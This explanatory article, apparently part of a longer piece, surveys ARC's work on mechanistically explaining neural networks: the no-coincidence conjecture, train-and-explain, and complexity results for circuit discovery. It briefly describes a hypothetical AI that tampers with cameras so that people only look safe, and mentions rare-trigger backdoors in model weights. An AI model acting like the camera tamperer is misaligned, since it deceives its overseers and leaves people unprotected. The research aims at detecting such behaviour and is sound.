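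In 2025, Eric Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which combine logic gates so that no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

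$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and roughly a thousand of their outputs should too. The chance that none do is about $10^{-445}$. Some circuits have the property anyway. For a circuit that flips every bit, the reason is obvious, since zeros at the end become ones.

The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is a fast program $V$ that reads a circuit $C$ and a string $\pi$, and meets two conditions:

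- For every circuit with property $P$, some reasonably short $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The string $\pi$ doesn't have to be a proof. For example, a circuit might leave its first $n$ bits unchanged and scramble the rest. The last $n$ bits of its output then depend on only $2^n$ different cases, so the chance of property $P$ rises to about $1/e$, or 37%. When such a circuit does have the property, there may be no further explanation, so $V$ has to accept that observation as enough. It will then also accept similar circuits that lack the property.

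An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC rejected it partly because $V$ could run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore $\pi$. Testing random inputs doesn't work for property $P$, because with $n = 100$, an input that breaks the property turns up about once in $10^{30}$ tries.

If $V$ could never accept a circuit that lacked the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most experts doubt that claim. The 99% condition makes the conjecture much weaker. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms.

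Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. ARC found that other researchers were divided about the intuition behind it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Even if it is true, so that short explanations exist for these circuits and a computer can check them, finding one might take longer than the age of the universe.

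### Gliders

In a 2022 piece for ARC, Christiano argued that searching for an explanation could be feasible. If an explanation takes no more bits to write down than the model does, trying every possible explanation would take no longer than trying every possible model. Developers don't train models by trying them all, but the same reasoning might apply to each step of training. If a step changes the model only slightly, the explanation may need only an equally small change to account for the new model. Christiano thought that if this held for a search that tries small random changes, it would very plausibly hold for gradient descent too.

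He then gave a counterexample to his own assumption about size. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid is live or dead, and changes at every step according to how many of its neighbours are live. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but an explanation of what happens on the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. There are $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times as many patterns of that size to try as there are sets of rules of that length.

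The best-known pattern is the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Suppose a model simulates the game from a random start and predicts the readings of two sensors, A and B. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were unrelated, B would fire at a fixed delay after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The explanation is that gliders pass A and then reach B.

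Christiano responds to the counterexample by arguing that gliders can cause a large correlation only if they appear often, in which case a search can find them. Suppose each cell starts live or dead with equal probability. A glider surrounded by dead cells fills a square of 25 cells and comes in 16 forms, so a given square contains one with probability $16/2^{25}$, or about one in two million. A grid of a billion cells will start with about 500 gliders. A search that examined as many cells as the simulation does would find them too. Any pattern that such a search missed would usually be too rare to affect the sensors.

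Christiano therefore replaced the limit on size with a limit on computation, under which finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding the model and running it. He said only that this looked plausible and that ARC had found no clear counterexample.

The argument has a gap, because the search must also identify a glider as part of the explanation when it finds one. A necessary piece may not improve the score until the search has found another necessary piece, as with the AND and OR gates in Hilton's circuit, so a search could find it many times and discard it each time.

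Running the model will also almost never reveal a backdoor that only one input in a trillion triggers. Training, not chance, put the backdoor in the weights, so the relevant compute budget for finding an explanation is the amount of compute used in training.

### Explaining a model while it trains

ARC's matching sampling principle is the standard that a mechanistic estimate should do at least as well as random sampling. The basic version requires only that a suitable explanation exists. The "train and explain" version, in *Competing with sampling*, also requires that a program can find the explanation within this budget.

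Let $T$ be a training algorithm that takes a random seed $s$ and returns a network's weights. The seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of training data at each step. The principle claims that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes the same seed, returns an explanation, and satisfies

$$\text{Time}(E) \le O(\text{Time}(T)).$$

Given the same seed as $T$, $E$ can follow the whole training run and build the explanation as $T$ builds the network. The estimator's error has the same limit as in the basic version, but the limit now applies on average over seeds as well as contexts.

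If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the total time doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. But the formula allows any constant multiple of the training time, so an explaining algorithm could take 50 times as long as training and still satisfy it.

Under the principle, each training algorithm has some explaining algorithm, but there may be no general way to construct it. Researchers would still have to design one for gradient descent. This may be manageable because developers use only a few training methods, but the search would still be hard.

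ARC has made limited progress on this version. For its partly trained two-layer networks, it believes it can learn the necessary information alongside training. ARC suspects that an explanation should be a compressed description of the weights. If so, it says, it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find the compression.

AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why a short description isn't enough. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, but using this description means repeating the entire training run. ARC suggests that the explanation might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run.

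### Telling good actions from bad ones

Christiano also connected the difficulty of finding explanations with a more basic problem. In his example, an AI system predicts the consequences of possible actions, some of which keep people safe while others tamper with the cameras so that people look safe. If protecting people becomes harder, tampering eventually becomes the more common way to get a good-looking result. A powerful search for actions that look good will then mostly find tampering, unless there is a way to tell the two apart.

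Christiano uses the term "tractability of discrimination" for the assumption that an efficient method can find a way to tell them apart. If this assumption is false, even perfect labels for a huge number of situations would not be enough to train a system to report whether people are safe. He hoped that an argument for it would lead to a similar argument about explanations, but in 2022 he had no strong argument in either case and no convincing counterexample.

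One of Christiano's test cases comes from prime numbers. If $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then dividing $a^{p-1}$ by $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. This gives a quick test for primes, but a few composite numbers also pass. For example, 561 is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, but it passes for every $a$ that shares no factor with it. So a number can pass for two different reasons. Mathematicians found fast tests that separate primes from these composites in the 1970s, more than 300 years after Pierre de Fermat stated the fact behind the quick test. Christiano wanted to know whether a program could mechanically turn the quick test into a better one.

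A specific enough explanation would let us tell good actions from bad ones. But a trained classifier might also do this reliably without explaining anything, so even a proof that telling them apart is tractable wouldn't show how hard it is to find an explanation.

### Which circuits are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved results about how much computation it takes to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate component. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

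They found that the amount of computation needed depends on what the search has to return. A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are switched off, and the interesting task is to find one below a given size.

| What the search must return | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Believed to be harder still |
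| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons to patch so that the output becomes that of another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one indispensable neuron | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that fire on one set of inputs and not on another | Fast | Unknown |

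A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast method for finding answers in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. Even finding a small circuit that reproduces the model's output on a single input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work on every input, checking a candidate is difficult too, because the check must rule out any input on which the circuit and the model disagree.

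Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't make the hard problems easy. Neither does accepting a sufficient circuit that is larger than the smallest one by up to some fixed number of neurons.

Circuits with at least one indispensable neuron, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, are much easier to find. If a program removes 1,000 neurons one at a time, in any order, the circuit works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The program can find such a point in about ten tests by checking the halfway point, keeping whichever half contains a change from working to failing, and repeating. But the circuit it returns might contain one indispensable neuron and 500 useless ones.

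ACDC tests each connection once. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a method this fast is unlikely to solve the hard problems but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This could explain why some of ACDC's circuits look interesting but still contain parts that don't matter.

### A stricter definition can make the search easier

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In their example, a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six parts by exclusive-or (XOR). Part 1 carries $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 each carry $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 each carry $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and part 6 is always 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is $x_2$.

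| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Example | Tests with 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | About 10 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part | 1, 2, 3 | Up to about a million |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts | 2, 4 | About 1,000, under a condition |
| Smallest possible | No smaller circuit works | 1 | $2^{1000}$ if a program tries them all |

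The condition for subset-minimal circuits is that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The example fails this condition because part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter standard of faithfulness can guarantee the condition. This standard requires the circuit to match the network over a continuous region of inputs, and to keep matching it when the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in that region could produce. Given a further assumption about which activations can occur together, a simple search that tries to remove each part once will then find a subset-minimal circuit.

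The search needs fewer tests, but each one takes much longer. In an experiment on a network that classifies small photographs, Hadad and colleagues required circuits to match the network throughout a region around each input. A search that tested only sampled inputs took 0.23 seconds on average, but just 46.5% of its circuits held up across the region. When a program certified the match, every circuit held up, but the search took about 50 minutes. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the certified search took about ten minutes. The sampling search took 0.31 seconds, but only 19% of its circuits held up. These networks are much smaller than language models, and certification methods don't yet scale to the largest models.

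### What hard cases mean for trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast method can find small circuits in every network, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most experts believe is impossible. This is a worst-case result, and the hard cases may be peculiar networks that training never produces. Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers still train networks that work well.

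Modern solvers can often solve NP-complete problems too. Hadad and colleagues look for small sets of parts such that every working circuit includes at least one part from each set. If every circuit needs part 1 or part 2, and also part 2 or part 3, then it must contain part 2 or both of the others. Finding the smallest selection of parts that meets all such requirements is NP-complete. In some of their runs, this selection was itself a certified circuit, so they knew that no smaller one existed.

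Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. This is weak evidence, because the results could differ even if the search were easy. Methods could disagree because researchers test circuits in different ways, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found, or because a network has many equally good circuits, as in the small networks for exclusive-or.

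The hardness results also don't apply directly to ARC's plan, because they mostly concern small circuits, while ARC allows an explanation as large as the network and doesn't require it to be a circuit. A large explanation may be much easier to find than the smallest one, just as finding some route through a city is easier than finding the shortest.

### Structure hidden in finished weights

ARC has a more direct reason to worry, which comes from cryptography. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This method would rewrite a program to hide its workings without changing its outputs. If two programs of equal size give the same outputs, nobody could feasibly tell which of them a rewritten version came from. For example, one program might compute exclusive-or by the "not both" account and the other by the "one alone" account, and no realistic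 observer could tell their rewritten versions apart.

A neural network's weights are also a program. If they were scrambled in this way, researchers could not recover how the network originally worked by analyzing the finished weights, however good their definition of an explanation was.

ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. Someone who saw two large primes multiplied knows the factors, even if nobody could work them out from the product. In one of ARC's examples, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the explanation gains this fact when the model does, an estimate of how often the model causes harm can take it into account. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model would be infeasible, but extracting them from the training process is likely possible.

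The obfuscation argument is about the worst case too, so it doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles weights. Watching training is also harder than the primes example suggests, because each step of gradient descent slightly changes a vast number of weights, and none of these changes is labeled. The record of training may contain information that is hidden in the finished weights, but a program still has to search for it.

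Only someone with access to the training run can use this approach. An outside auditor who has only the final weights would have to rely on the developer's record or repeat the training.

### What a failed search can show

Even if searching for explanations turns out to take too much computation, a definition would let researchers measure how the running time grows. Hilton's circuit has eight inputs, and its explanation takes 23 bits. A 16-input version built the same way would need 47 bits. A search that tried every combination would take $2^{24}$ times as long on the larger circuit, or about 17 million times. A search whose running time grew only with the square of the number of bits would take about four times as long. Researchers could run a search on circuits of several sizes to see which kind of growth they get. They would know when each search had succeeded, because they planted the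 explanation and know its score.

When a search for an explanation of a natural network ends in a poor score, the score doesn't show why the search failed. ARC has no adequate estimate for its 432-parameter network. It may have missed a good explanation, or the network may have none of the kind ARC wants. To tell which, researchers need a limit on how good any explanation could be. Hadad and colleagues can calculate such a limit for circuits because they have defined exactly what counts as a faithful circuit and as a small one. If the best circuit found has 20 parts and every faithful circuit needs at least 18, more searching can remove at most two parts.
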